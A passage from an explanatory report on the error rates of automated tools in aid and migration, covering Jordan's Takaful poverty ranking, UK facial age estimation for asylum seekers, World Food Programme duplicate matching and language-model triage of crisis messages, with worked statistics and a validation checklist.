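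Cars cause a similar problem. A car less than five years old disqualifies a household, and an older one lowers its chances. In Burbaita, a poor village in the south, residents said they needed old cars to fetch water. Some had registered theirs in someone else's name, and one local activist had six or seven cars registered in his, so the records understate the owners' assets and greatly overstate the activist's.

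The application form can also introduce errors. The Fund does not accept living expenses that exceed income by more than about 20%. It introduced this rule because many applicants had reported high expenses and no income. Ten applicants told Human Rights Watch that they had raised their stated income or lowered their expenses to get the form accepted. The ranking uses the stated income if it is higher than the estimate from the 57 indicators. A man who had lost his job entered an income of 300 dinars ($423) a month to avoid an error message, which could have moved him down the list.

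The error in household size is different because it comes from a rule. The ranking counts only Jordanian members, and Jordanian women generally cannot pass their citizenship to children they have with a foreign husband. The ranking therefore treats a woman with a Syrian husband and three children as living alone. Changing the rule would correct this, but more data or better-fitted weights would not.

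Human Rights Watch interviewed 70 people, 36 of whom had applied to Takaful as individuals or families. Rejected applicants often had to guess why, since the notice said only that they were "not among the poorest". The interviews show convincingly how indicators can mislead, but not how often. The Fund replied that no single indicator excludes anyone, except owning a newer car or a business worth 3,000 dinars or more, and that about 25% of recipients own a car.

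### The argument over targeting

The World Bank defended Takaful to Human Rights Watch as one of Jordan's most redistributive and cost-effective programmes. It repeated the claim in *Jordan's National Aid Fund Cash Transfer Program* (2024), which describes the programme as recognised best practice. Human Rights Watch cites an International Labour Organization finding that, even with Takaful, Jordan's social assistance reached fewer than a third of officially poor people. These claims are compatible because the Bank's is mainly about inclusion errors and the criticism is mainly about exclusion errors. A programme can be highly redistributive because most of its recipients are poor, and still miss most poor people.

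Human Rights Watch wants Jordan to stop ranking households and pay everyone in broad groups, such as children and older people. This would remove the errors from estimating income. The main objection is that a fixed budget would then provide less for each person. Aiken and colleagues simulated this trade-off in Togo, counting an extra dollar eight times as much for someone living on $1 a day as for someone on $2. Sharing $4 million equally among 154,238 registrants would give each about $26, while paying 29% of them would give each recipient about $89. Every targeting method they tested did better than equal payments if the programme chose the share of registrants to pay well.

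That result holds for a fixed sum divided among people who have already registered. It is a good argument for ranking in a short emergency, but a weaker one in a permanent programme whose budget a government can change. Human Rights Watch cites an estimate that a modest package of universal benefits in Jordan would cost 280 million dinars in its first year, rising to slightly above 2% of national income by 2035. According to Zawya's *Jordan*, the Fund's monthly transfers in 2025 totalled 21.2 million dinars, or about 254 million a year. The first year of universal benefits would cost only a little more, but most current recipients would probably get less unless the government also kept some targeted aid.

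Jordan has instead expanded the targeted programme, from 120,000 households in 2022 to 198,868 in 2025. The World Bank has disbursed $111 million of a $400 million package for social protection, according to Ammon News' *World Bank disburses $111mln to Jordan's Social Protection Program*. The government expected to launch a new social registry by June 2026, after missing a target of late 2025. Janz and Nimeh (2025) found that the cash programme increased children's school enrolment but had limited success in raising household income and assets. These effects on recipients do not show whether the ranking chose the right households.

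### What appeals can reveal

Jordanian applicants learn whether they have been selected, so they can challenge the result. The Fund received about 100,000 appeals between January and October 2022. It had 107 employees for the whole programme, which amounts to more than 900 appeals per employee. The Fund said it had trained staff to handle complaints and had responded to 98% of them, but the response to one woman's appeal confirmed the original decision without explaining it.

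Appeals are best at correcting wrong facts. One man in Burbaita had transferred his car to another owner 15 days earlier, but the government's records still listed it as his. Someone in his position can prove the mistake if the notice lists the record that counted against him. An appeal cannot normally change the weight on electricity use or the rule about foreign children, because the decision may be correct under the formula. Appeals also don't help people who never applied, and a household that receives money by mistake has no reason to report it.

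A household that wins its appeal also needs a place in the program. If every place is taken, the Fund must find more money or remove someone else, who may be nearly as poor. Keeping some places in reserve avoids this, but the Fund then pays fewer people in the first round.

The number of appeals is hard to interpret as evidence of errors. The Fund attributed the 100,000 appeals to tighter eligibility rules, and some of those applicants may have been correctly refused. Few appeals would not show that errors were rare, because applicants may not know they can appeal. In a 2020 survey by the Fund and UNICEF, 75% of applicants did not know that they could complain about registration. It would be more useful to know what share of appeals succeed and which records turn out to be wrong. If most successful appeals concerned cars, for instance, the Fund would know to check its link to the vehicle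 register. Zawya reports that the Fund fully addressed all complaints in 2025, but this could include complaints it rejected.

As with damage maps and X-ray software, estimating the misses requires a random sample of the households that the ranking rejected, whether or not they appealed. The Fund surveyed 36,866 households in 2025, so it has the staff to do this. Households that never applied would need a separate sample drawn from the whole population. Togo's national survey drew such a sample by picking 540 small areas at random and then 12 households in each.

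## Face analysis of displaced people: age estimates and duplicate registrations

The rankings in Togo and Jordan used phone records, surveys and government files. Other software analyses photographs of people's faces. The UK Home Office, which handles immigration, plans to use such software to estimate the age of asylum seekers who say they are children. The World Food Programme uses it to find people who may have registered twice for aid. An age estimator gives an age in years from one photograph, while a matching system compares two photographs and scores how likely they are to show the same person.

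### The Home Office's plan

In July 2025, the government announced that it aimed to bring age estimation into the asylum system by 2026, according to EIN's *Home Office to trial AI estimation tool for assessing age*. The Home Office now plans to test the technology in 2026 and use it at the border in 2027, according to its guide *Facial age estimation*, published on 29 May 2026. It has dropped the idea of using X-rays and scans. In May it gave Cognitec, a German company, a £322,000 contract, according to Biometric Update's *From phrenology to performance data, UK immigration age estimation debate intensifies*.

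At present, immigration officers who doubt a person's claimed age make an initial decision based on the person's appearance and demeanour, often soon after the person has arrived by small boat. They may treat someone without documents as an adult only if two officers independently conclude that the person's appearance and demeanour "very strongly suggest" an age "significantly over 18". If the case doesn't meet that standard but they still have doubts, they treat the person as a child and refer the case to a local authority, whose social workers often make a fuller assessment.

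The Home Office presents the software as a quick, cheap and repeatable way for officers to test their own judgement, and says the decision will remain theirs. Officers who are satisfied that someone is a child would not use it. The ministry is right that mistaking an adult for a child, or a child for an adult, can harm children. An adult placed in a school or children's home may endanger the children there, and some children claim to be adults to avoid being separated from their friends.

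Objectors disagree about whether the UK should abandon its plan for AI facial age estimation. Human Rights Watch's *The UK's Discriminatory AI Experiment on Child Refugees* (2026) calls on the government to scrap it. The British Association of Social Workers expects "major safeguarding mistakes", according to Local Government Lawyer. The Refugee and Migrant Children's Consortium, a coalition of charities, accepts that the software might help with initial decisions. But it wants independent validation and published tests first, and it says an estimate should never settle a case, according to EIN's *Report warns of risks in using AI facial age estimation*.

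Lighthouse Reports' *Asylum by Algorithm* describes how the Home Office disbanded its advisory committee on age estimation days before the plan's announcement. Scientists on the committee therefore had little chance to examine the plan. Tim Cole, a medical statistician who sat on the committee, suspects that ministers expected its members to be "quite damning". The Home Office has since commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, to review the reports of its trials.

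### What an average error hides

Developers usually report the mean absolute error (MAE), the average gap between estimated and true age:

MAE = (1/n) × Σ |estimated age − true age|.

The Home Office puts the error of the best systems at around 2.5 years for people aged 16 to 18. This figure doesn't show whether the estimates are too high or too low. Suppose one system overestimates everyone's age by 2.5 years, and another overestimates half of the ages and underestimates the other half by the same amount. Both have a mean absolute error of 2.5 years, but the first estimates every 16-year-old to be 18.5, while the second does so for only half of them.

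An officer who must decide whether someone is over 18 needs to know the software's error rates near that age. A false positive is a child classed as an adult, and a miss is an adult classed as a child. To guard against false positives, users often set a challenge age, a threshold some years above the legal one. Shops commonly use 25 for products restricted to people over 18 and ask anyone who looks younger for identification.

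The table shows the effect of a challenge age if estimates follow a bell curve centred on the true age with a standard deviation of three years (an MAE of about 2.4 years).

| True age and error | Threshold 18 | Threshold 21 | Threshold 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16, classed as an adult | 25% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 17, classed as an adult | 37% | 9% | 0.4% |
| 19, classed as a child | 37% | 75% | 98% |
| 22, classed as a child | 9% | 37% | 84% |
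| 30, classed as a child | Under 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% |

With a buffer of seven years, the software classes almost no children as adults, but it also classes nearly every young adult as a child. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people whose age officers dispute, 300 are 16, 300 are 17, 200 are 19 and 200 are 22. At a threshold of 18, the software would class 495 of them as adults, including 187 children. At a threshold of 25, it would class only 38 as adults, including about two children. Of the other 962, 62% would be children, compared with 60% of the whole group, so an officer would learn almost nothing from an estimate below 25.

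An age estimate gives an officer more information than a yes or no, but it can still mislead. In this group, an officer who treated everyone estimated at exactly 19 as an adult would be wrong 57% of the time, because the group has more children than adults and the estimates are so spread out. At an estimate of 25, the chance that the person was a child would be about 7%.

The buffer works better in a shop because a 20-year-old the software sends to the till can show a driving licence. At the border, the fallback is a social worker's assessment, which takes far longer. The Home Office's guide says a buffer could match the margin officers already apply, but gives no number. Until the Home Office chooses one, nobody can say how many children the software would class as adults in practice.

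### Results by age, sex and region

The main independent tests come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) ran developers' algorithms on around 11 million official photographs of people whose ages were on record, and they have since added new algorithms. The table gives results for five algorithms from the August 2025 edition. The mean absolute error (MAE) is for people aged 18 to 24. The other columns show the share of 17-year-olds whom the software estimated to be 25 or over. All the figures come from well-lit photographs taken at US immigration offices.

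| Algorithm | MAE, years | All groups | East African girls | East African boys | East European girls | East European boys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec (000) | 2.5 | 2.7% | 8% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Idemia (002) | 2.6 | 1.9% | 3% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Innovatrics (001) | 2.3 | 4.8% | 17% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| Dermalog (002) | 3.6 | 15.2% | 11% | 7% | 31% | 6% |
| Neurotechnology (000) | 3.7 | 35.3% | 39% | 76% | 12% | 6% |

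Innovatrics has a lower mean absolute error (MAE) than Idemia but estimates that two and a half times as many 17-year-olds are 25 or over. A ministry that chose its supplier by MAE would pick the worse of the two for this purpose. Bias also varies by supplier. Cognitec's software does worst on East African girls, Neurotechnology's on East African boys and Dermalog's on East European girls. Some of the groups are small, and the 8% figure for Cognitec has a margin of three percentage points either way. Even so, the algorithm that officers will use needs its own test, because a general claim that "the technology" is biased against one group may not hold for it.

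The false positive rate also rises steeply with age. Cognitec's algorithm put 0.3% of 14-year-olds at 25 or over, compared with 1.6% of 16-year-olds and 2.7% of 17-year-olds. A test with many 14-year-olds would understate the error rate for unaccompanied children seeking asylum in the UK, most of whom are 16 or 17, according to the consortium. The 2.7% is also several times the 0.4% in the worked example, so large overestimates are more common than they would be if errors followed a simple bell curve.

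Cognitec submitted a newer version of its software in April 2026. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, extracted the data behind NIST's published charts and found that, at a threshold of 18 with no buffer, the software classed more than a third of 16-year-olds as adults from immigration-office photographs and more than two-thirds from border photographs. NIST (2026) describes the border photographs as webcam images that often show a turned head or poor light. In the worked example, 25% of 16-year-olds were classed as adults. To reach two-thirds, the software would have to overestimate their ages by about three years on average.

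Across all four of NIST's photograph collections, the newer version estimated that more than half of West African 16-year-olds were over 18, compared with less than a quarter of East European 16-year-olds. Adding a buffer, by setting the threshold above 18, lowers both rates but increases the ratio between them. A West African 16-year-old was more than twice as likely as an East European one to be a false positive at a threshold of 18, and more than ten times as likely at a threshold of 24.

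This follows from the shape of a bell curve. Suppose the software estimates the age of 16-year-olds at 17 on average in one group and 19 in another, with a standard deviation of three years in both. A threshold of 18 would misclassify 37% of the first group and 63% of the second as adults. Raising the threshold to 24 as a buffer would lower those shares to 1% and 5%. The gap shrinks from 26 percentage points to four, but the second group's risk goes from under twice the first group's to almost five times. The growing ratio is a reason to correct the software, but a poor reason to refuse a buffer, because the buffer still greatly reduces the risk for children in the second group.

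Cognitec told Lighthouse Reports that every algorithm in NIST's test shows such differences, and that its own are low for software of similar accuracy. The 2025 results partly support this. NIST summarises differences between groups with a Gini coefficient, where 0 means equal error rates. For 17-year-old boys from six regions, Cognitec scored 0.53, lower than the 0.58 and 0.75 of Idemia's two algorithms. In a comparison that includes girls but covers only three regions, Cognitec scored 0.74, higher than Idemia's 0.59 and 0.65.

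### Faces after a hard journey

NIST's photographs show visa applicants in Mexico, people under arrest in the United States, immigration applicants and travellers at the US border. Few of these people are likely to have just crossed a sea in a small boat. The regional comparisons include Sudan and Afghanistan, but not Eritrea or any country in the Middle East. The Refugee and Migrant Children's Consortium argues that hunger, illness, trauma and long journeys can change how a young person looks, and that 17- and 19-year-olds already look much alike.

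The closest test is described in an unpublished internal Home Office report from April 2025, which Lighthouse Reports obtained through a leak. The test covered seven algorithms and used 2.5 million images, mostly from visas and residence permits. About 500 people in the test had photographs from their first encounter with officials. The best supplier's software, which may or may not have been Cognitec's, estimated that the average 17-year-old was over 18. Its average error was twice as large for Sub-Saharan African men and boys as for other groups, and it was 4.6 years for Sub-Saharan African girls. In 2025, Sub-Saharan Africans were the largest group among asylum seekers whose age officials questioned.

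The Home Office's testers suspected that stress and travel had made some people look older, but they could not confirm it. The first-encounter photographs were also of worse quality than later pictures of the same people, so either the journey or the camera could explain the errors. In a better trial, staff would photograph new arrivals twice on the same day, once with the border camera and once in good light. If the errors disappeared in the second picture, the Home Office could fix them by buying lamps and better cameras. If they remained and then faded over the following months, better cameras would not help.

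Even 500 people are too few for separate results by sex and region. If 50 of them were girls from one region and the actual false positive rate for that group was 5%, the estimate would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. People whose age is in dispute also seldom have a reliable birth certificate, so testers must either leave them out or compare the software's estimates with a social worker's assessments, which are themselves judgements.

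### The errors officers already make

The software was not in operational use when the Home Office published its guide, so the errors in these tests had not harmed a child at the border by then. The documented errors in asylum cases were made by officers. A boy from central Africa told Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, that border officials had said he was too tall to be 16, recorded his age as 26 and sent him to live with hundreds of adults.

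Between July and December 2025, officers assessed 1,885 people as adults. Later assessments found that 326 of them, or 17%, were children, according to Biometric Update's *UK migrant age assessment errors intensify debate over biometric age estimation*. This share is a minimum because another 377 cases were still open and many other people never had a full assessment. If all 377 proved to be children, the share would be 37%.

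A government inspector found a much higher rate in a sample of 100 initial decisions from 2023–24. *Classified Before Heard* (Jha, 2026) reports that local authorities later decided the cases of 29 people whom the Home Office had treated as adults, and found that 22 of them (76%) were children. This figure is compatible with the 17% because it covers only cases that reached a local authority and received a decision, and people with a strong claim to be children are presumably more likely to get that far.

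The 17% is the share of officers' adult decisions that were wrong, while the software's figure of more than two-thirds is the share of 16-year-olds it classed as adults, so the two figures do not show whether officers are more accurate. A fair comparison would test officers and the software on the same people, and then test officers who have the estimate against officers who do not. The Home Office's guide reports no such trial. It also gives no count of adults whom officers treated as children, so the public cannot judge how common that error is.

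### What follows an age decision

If officers treat someone as a child, that person goes to a local authority and keeps a child's protection while social workers consider the case. A person treated as an adult immediately loses most of that protection. Jha explains that they go into adult accommodation, may be detained and no longer have a responsible adult with them at the asylum interview. Officers usually make the decision before the young person has spoken to a lawyer, and there is no right of appeal. The only direct legal challenge is judicial review, in which a court examines whether the decision was lawful.

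A young person treated as an adult can still reach a local authority for a full assessment, and more than half of the 1,885 did. But a dispute can take months or years, according to HIAS+JCORE (2026), a refugee charity, and a 17-year-old may turn 18 before it ends. Helpful evidence, such as school records, relatives' accounts or a social worker's observations over several weeks, is rarely available on the day of arrival. The Refugee and Migrant Children's Consortium complained in *Lost Childhoods* (2025) that the Home Office did not monitor what happened to those it treated as adults. The figures for late 2025 are an improvement, but they still omit children whom nobody refers.

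The current rule requires two officers to reach the same view independently, and the software could weaken that protection. The officers' errors are probably already related because both see the same tired face. If both also see the software's estimate of 26, their agreement is even weaker evidence, and the estimate may sway them when they would otherwise have had doubts.

Under a safer rule, an estimate could lead officers to treat someone as a child but never as an adult. Two officers would first record their views without it. If both thought the person was significantly over 18 but the estimate fell below the challenge age, they would treat the person as a child until social workers had decided. This could reduce the number of children in adult accommodation and could not increase it, unless officers became less careful because they expected the software to catch their mistakes. But more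 adults would spend time in children's services. With a challenge age of 25, the estimate would overturn almost every decision that a 19-year-old was an adult, so the ministry would have to pay for many more assessments.

### Searching a register for duplicates

The World Food Programme needs to know whether two registrations belong to the same person, because every duplicate ration uses money that could feed someone else. In an interview for *AI is an accelerator, not replacement for humans* (Mukherjee, 2026), the agency's chief data officer, Magan Naidoo, described a system that compares photographs across millions of records. He said the agency's human teams took an immense amount of time to go through such records and still made errors.

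A matching system can be very accurate for each comparison and still produce many false matches, because it makes so many comparisons. If f is the chance that photographs of two different people match and the system searches N records, then, if the comparisons are independent,

chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − f)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−fN).

The table shows the result for one new registrant when f is one in a million.

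| Records searched | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | Over 99.9% |

An agency could pilot the system in a camp of 10,000 people and see almost no false matches when new families register. If it then extended the same software to a whole country, it could find that most searches produce a false match. To keep the chance of a false match at 1% per search in a register of a million people, the false match rate for a single comparison, f, would have to be about one in 100 million.

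False matches grow faster still when an agency checks an entire register against itself, because N records make N(N − 1)/2 pairs. A million records make about 500 billion pairs, and so about 500,000 false matches at a false match rate of one in a million. Suppose 10,000 people have registered twice and the system finds 95% of them. Then 9,500 of the 509,500 flagged pairs would be real duplicates, a precision of under 2%. At two minutes a pair, staff would need about 17,000 hours to review them all.

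A stricter threshold helps a great deal. If it lowered f to one in 100 million and the share of duplicates found to 90%, staff would have 14,000 pairs to review, of which 9,000 would be genuine duplicates. An agency could also reduce N by searching within only one district, but it would then miss anyone who had registered in two districts.

Real comparisons are not independent, because siblings look alike and often register in the same place. False matches will therefore concentrate on some families and may flag them repeatedly. For a given average rate, this means fewer people are affected, but each of them gets more false matches. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, notes that facial recognition also has higher false positive rates for Black and Asian faces, and for Black women in particular. If f were ten times as high for one group, each member would get about ten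 false matches in a search of a million similar records, and an average rate for the whole register would hide this.

### Food aid while staff check a match

The interview with Naidoo gives no error rates and does not describe what happens to a family's food while staff check a match. The false matches above are therefore an estimated risk, not documented harm by the World Food Programme. The calculation does show that outcomes depend heavily on the rule an agency adopts.

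Suppose each registration in the 14,000 pairs from the stricter search brings one ration. If the agency suspends both registrations in every pair, it stops 9,000 duplicate rations. But it also cuts off the 9,000 people who registered twice, each of whom may still be entitled to one ration, and up to 10,000 people who only resemble someone else. If it suspends just the newer registration in each pair, it stops the same 9,000 duplicates and wrongly cuts off up to 5,000 people. If it continues all the rations during the review, it cuts off nobody but gives out 9,000 extra rations at each distribution.

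Under the threshold formula, suspending the newer registration is better only if wrongly losing a ration is less than 1.8 times as bad as paying for a duplicate (9,000 divided by 5,000). For families who depend on the food, losing it is surely much worse than that. An agency should therefore keep providing the ration until someone confirms the match, unless the review takes so long that duplicates force it to cut everyone's rations.

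The reviewer also needs evidence beyond the two photographs. The system flagged them because they look alike, so a person who compares the same images may repeat the mistake, as volunteers can with a misleading satellite image. Names, household members and collection records provide separate evidence. The agency can also ask both registrants to come to the office on the same day, and if two people arrive, the match was false. No test for a disputed age is as simple or as conclusive, which is a strong reason for the Home Office to keep treating a young person as a child while their age is in doubt.

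## Language models that sort crisis information

After a disaster, an agency may receive more text messages, social media posts, news stories and updates from other organisations than its staff can read. Some teams now sort these with a language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever it receives. They ask it which messages are urgent, which reports are relevant or which sources are credible.

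### How a prompt becomes a classifier

A user can turn a language model into a classifier by writing a prompt that describes the categories, includes a message and asks for one label. The model replies in ordinary text, which other software matches to the list of permitted labels. A field officer who pastes messages into a general-purpose chatbot and asks which are urgent has also built a classifier, usually without testing it.

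Developers need messages that people have already labelled to train a model for one task. They adjust the model until its outputs match those labels. The model then gives each message a score for every label on a fixed list, so developers can set a threshold for each label.

After the February 2023 earthquakes in Turkey, volunteers used both a trained classifier and a generative model to build afetharita, a map of calls for help. According to Hugging Face's *Using Machine Learning to Aid Survivors and Race through Time*, generative models could make up labels that the rest of the software did not expect. For broad needs such as food and shelter, the volunteers therefore had people label tweets and used them to train a smaller text model. Training took about three minutes on one graphics processor. They focused on reducing misses and looked for the best threshold for each label. Another team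 used a generative model for more specific needs. These changed quickly, and the team could adjust the prompt without collecting new labels.

However, small changes in a prompt can change the results. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reworded a prompt about investors without changing its intended meaning. Rearranging the clauses shifted the results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings, while substituting synonyms shifted them by about 3 points, which could be due to chance. *What Is Actually Being Annotated* (2026) found this sensitivity mainly in tasks that call for interpretation. Labeling crisis information "urgent" or "credible" also calls for interpretation.

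Some of the instability comes from unclear instructions. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) compared 13 language models with three doctoral students on 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. Recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another, and the models disagreed most on texts that also divided people. Clarifying a vague definition increased agreement among all annotators, human and model. This is good evidence that a capable model can follow a clear definition as well as a careful person can, but it doesn't show that either would correctly judge whether a family is trapped.

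A language model can also give a confidence score for its label, but it generates both as text, so the score may not be a calibrated probability.

The model itself may also change. Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, point out that companies can silently update or discontinue the models they host, while a downloaded model stays the same. A clinic faces a similar problem when its X-ray software changes version, but a team that doesn't know its model has been updated has no reason to check its results again.

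### Propaganda in an analysis of Myanmar

The organisation Data Friendly Space made GANNET SituationHub, a platform that uses a language model to summarise humanitarian information. It works by retrieval-augmented generation: software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages, and the model writes an answer from them. People choose the sources in the collection, which Data Friendly Space advertises on its *GANNET SituationHub* page as "thousands of trusted sources".

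When a magnitude 7.7 earthquake struck Myanmar in March 2025, GANNET automatically took in new material about it. Some of this was government propaganda, according to *Beyond the algorithm*, an account Mahanta and Johnson wrote for Data Friendly Space. The Myanmar Information Management Unit, a United Nations information team, spotted the propaganda during a manual review. Data Friendly Space staff then overrode the system to exclude it from analysis meant to inform the response.

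The propaganda had the wording and layout of ordinary crisis reporting, and GANNET had no way to distinguish the two. Mahanta and Johnson do not describe a separate credibility label for each item. In effect, including an item in the collection marked it as credible. The mistake was to treat relevant material as credible. A classifier that checked only relevance could have been entirely correct, because a government statement about the earthquake is relevant even if it is propaganda.

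It is unclear how far the propaganda spread. Mahanta and Johnson write that it entered the analytical output before people caught it, but they don't say how many items got in or how long they stayed. Aid agencies were using the platform at the time. In a testimonial on the maker's site (Data Friendly Space, *Human Intelligence Powered by AI*), the Myanmar director of the aid agency Welthungerhilfe calls the platform very useful in building the agency's earthquake response. Other groups republish GANNET's work, as Progressive Voice did with GANNET SituationHub's *Myanmar Situation Analysis* (2025), and a later correction to the original may not reach those copies.

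Data Friendly Space now corrects isolated errors by hand before publication. Analysts record recurring errors for technical staff, who refine the prompts and the choice of sources. Outputs that affect aid allocation can also receive closer review than background information. The changes are sensible, but Mahanta and Johnson give no before-and-after error rates, so outsiders cannot tell how much the changes helped.

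Blocking state media would be simpler but would not solve the problem. Human Rights Myanmar's *Disinformation as a weapon in Myanmar* describes a network that includes state broadcasters, newspapers and military-aligned proxies. A blocklist of known outlets would miss new proxies and independent sites that repeat the network's claims. Blocking could also remove information that aid workers need, such as an official announcement about a closed road.

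Alternatives to government statements are scarce. ACAPS's *Myanmar Humanitarian data and analysis landscape* (2025) reports that limits on access and data sharing make every part of assessment difficult. In UNDP's *Hours after the Myanmar quake*, the information unit says it relied partly on private citizens and social media, whose reports it had to verify. An agency would often do better to keep a government statement but attribute it, as in "the government claims that the road is open".

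Checking sources for propaganda would not have caught two other GANNET errors. In one, the system cited a UNICEF appeal but took the information from a similar document about Cameroon, because it had imported and tagged the documents incorrectly. In the other, it reported on Gaza and the West Bank together, which obscured how severe conditions in Gaza were. Data Friendly Space fixed the second error by making the system report on each governorate separately.

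### Calls for help after the earthquakes in Turkey

After the 2023 earthquakes, researchers in Qatar worked with UNDP to sort tweets using a language model. In *AI-Driven Disaster Response and Displacement Monitoring*, Al-Emadi, Imran and colleagues (2026) processed over 94 million tweets in a month and kept about two million that mentioned a specific place. They tested three sorting methods on a random sample of 500 of these: a keyword search, the model Mistral-NeMo with a short prompt, and the same model with a longer prompt that described each category.

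| Category | Keywords: precision, recall | Short prompt: precision, recall | Long prompt: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for help | 49%, 24% | 55%, 48% | 69%, 23% |
| Reports of missing people | 100%, 2% | 52%, 99% | 46%, 100% |
| Shelter requests or offers | 100%, 20% | 73%, 40% | 75%, 38% |

The researchers chose the short prompt, which did best overall. With this prompt, the model found nearly every report of a missing person but missed 52% of general requests for help. Adding descriptions to the prompt halved the recall for these requests and raised precision. This is similar to the effect of raising a classification threshold, although nobody had set one.

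UNDP and other responders received the results as maps of need by district. These maps can still be useful when the model misses half the requests, as long as it misses a similar share in every district. If people in two districts each send 1,000 requests, and recall is 60% in the first and 30% in the second, the map shows 600 requests in the first and 300 in the second, so the first appears to need twice as much help. A sample of 500 tweets is far too small to check for such differences in recall across the 125 affected districts.

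A more specialised classifier appeared to do much better. In *Tweets Under the Rubble*, Toraman, Kucukkaya and colleagues (2023) trained a Turkish text model only to recognise calls for help, and it reached an F1 score of 98.3%. F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only if both are. But 418 of the 1,000 tweets they used were calls for help, partly because they drew 400 from a search for phrases such as "under the rubble". Only one person labelled each tweet.

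If precision and recall were both 98.3%, the classifier wrongly flagged about 7 of the other 582 tweets, or 1.2%. In a stream where 2% of tweets are calls for help, the same error rates would give a precision of about 62%, which would still be useful. But the two studies used different tweets and definitions, so they do not show how much of the difference comes from specialised training.

Small models can give a team many false positives. *Edge-Deployable LLMs for Classification and Value-of-Information Ranking of Disaster-Related Tweets* (Molek, Venable and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models that run on a laptop without an internet connection, using 77,484 tweets from 19 disasters. Gemma2 found 82% of requests for urgent needs, but only 9% of the tweets it flagged were such requests. For every 100 real requests, a reader would receive 82 along with about 830 other tweets. Even the best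 of the seven had an F1 of only 0.39 for this category, compared with 0.89 for reports of injured or dead people.

Molek and colleagues also scored messages by how many of six useful details they contained, such as the location and the number of people affected. Only 18 of 1,651 requests for urgent needs had four or more details, and 410 had none. The reference scores came from GPT-4o, a larger model, and one author checked its answers on 60 tweets. A dispatcher could use the score to find complete reports quickly, but it would be a poor measure of urgency because someone who types only "help us" may be in greater danger than someone who has time to write out an address.

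### Urgency across languages and scripts

Health services provide some of the best evidence on other languages. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) tested models on 3,153 real WhatsApp messages about pregnancy and newborn care in English, Nepali and five Indian languages. On average, four leading models labelled only about two-thirds of emergencies correctly and labelled the rest as non-urgent or as lacking enough information. Labelling an emergency as lacking information does less harm if a nurse promptly asks the sender for details. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

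Many people in India write their languages in Roman letters, including 83% of those who sent Hindi messages to this service. The models wrongly labelled 7.4% of non-urgent messages in Roman letters as emergencies, compared with 3.8% of those in the language's own script. Converting romanised messages to that script before classifying them recovered most of the lost performance. A team that tests only neatly written sentences would miss this problem.

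Small models can label the same report very differently depending on its language. Ticona and Anastasopoulos gave Llama 3.2 a report of a major gas leak in 30 languages. The model labeled it "critical" in English and Indonesian, "low" in Marathi and "not urgent" in Amharic. It gave a usable label for at least 80% of the 100 test scenarios in only 14 of the 30 languages. The researchers used a version with about a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They also translated the scenarios by machine, so some of the urgency may have been lost.

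They also report that people judged urgency consistently across languages. This claim is less certain, because the percentages they quote for people appear in the chart they assign to the model, and vice versa. Only two native speakers of each of the four languages took part.

Better instructions can reduce misses. Noora Health, a non-profit organisation, uses a language model to help nurses in India find emergencies among more than 50,000 medical queries a month. In *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India*, Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) replaced a plain list of danger signs in the prompt with the rules clinicians follow. For example, reduced movement of the fetus is an emergency in the second or third trimester but not in the first. On a test set with 147 emergencies, misses fell from 64 to 24, while false positives rose from about 44 to 87. In Turkey, the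 longer prompt had increased misses for general requests, so a team can't assume that adding detail will help.

Noora Health then split the work into two steps, so that the model now extracts symptoms from the message and fixed rules decide whether they amount to an emergency. This version missed 28 emergencies and the earlier one missed 24, a difference too small to show which is more accurate. But with the new version, clinicians can trace a mistake to the translation, the extracted symptoms or a rule, and can correct a rule themselves.

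In use, nurses marked 17.8% of the flags as false alarms, compared with 38% in the test. The true rate is probably higher, because emergencies made up a third of the test messages and are likely to be rarer in daily use, which would normally increase the share of false alarms. The 48 rules clinicians have added since the launch may have reduced false alarms, but Jagga and colleagues acknowledge that busy nurses do not always correct the labels properly.

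### A test for a small team

Language models need local validation as much as other classifiers do, since *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) finds that performance varies with the prompt, the task and the model. A small team can do a basic version in a few days:

1. Write down what each label means, with borderline examples. "Urgent" might mean that someone could die or suffer serious harm within 24 hours without help.
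2. Draw 200 messages at random from the team's own recent material, whether or not the classifier flagged them.
3. Have two people label every message separately, without seeing the classifier's output.
4. Add more urgent messages, and more messages in each of the less common languages.
5. Run the classifier with the exact model and prompt the team will use, and record both.
6. Count misses and false positives separately for each group.

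The two people will disagree about some messages. At Noora Health, two clinicians agreed on 83% of messages. At that rate, they would disagree on 34 in a sample of 200. The team should discuss these disagreements and clarify the definition before counting any of them as classifier errors. If the team then rewrites the prompt to fix the errors it found, it needs fresh messages for the final test, because the new prompt may work well only on the old ones.

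Suppose 6 of the 200 random messages are urgent. The classifier flags all 6 but also flags 20 of the other 194, so it makes 20 errors in 200, a rate of 10%. The true rate could be somewhat higher or lower. With p as the observed error rate and n as the number of messages, a 95% interval is

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96.

Finding 20 errors in a sample of 200 messages suggests a true error rate of about 7 to 15%, which is precise enough for many decisions. The estimate for urgent messages is far less certain because the sample contains only six.

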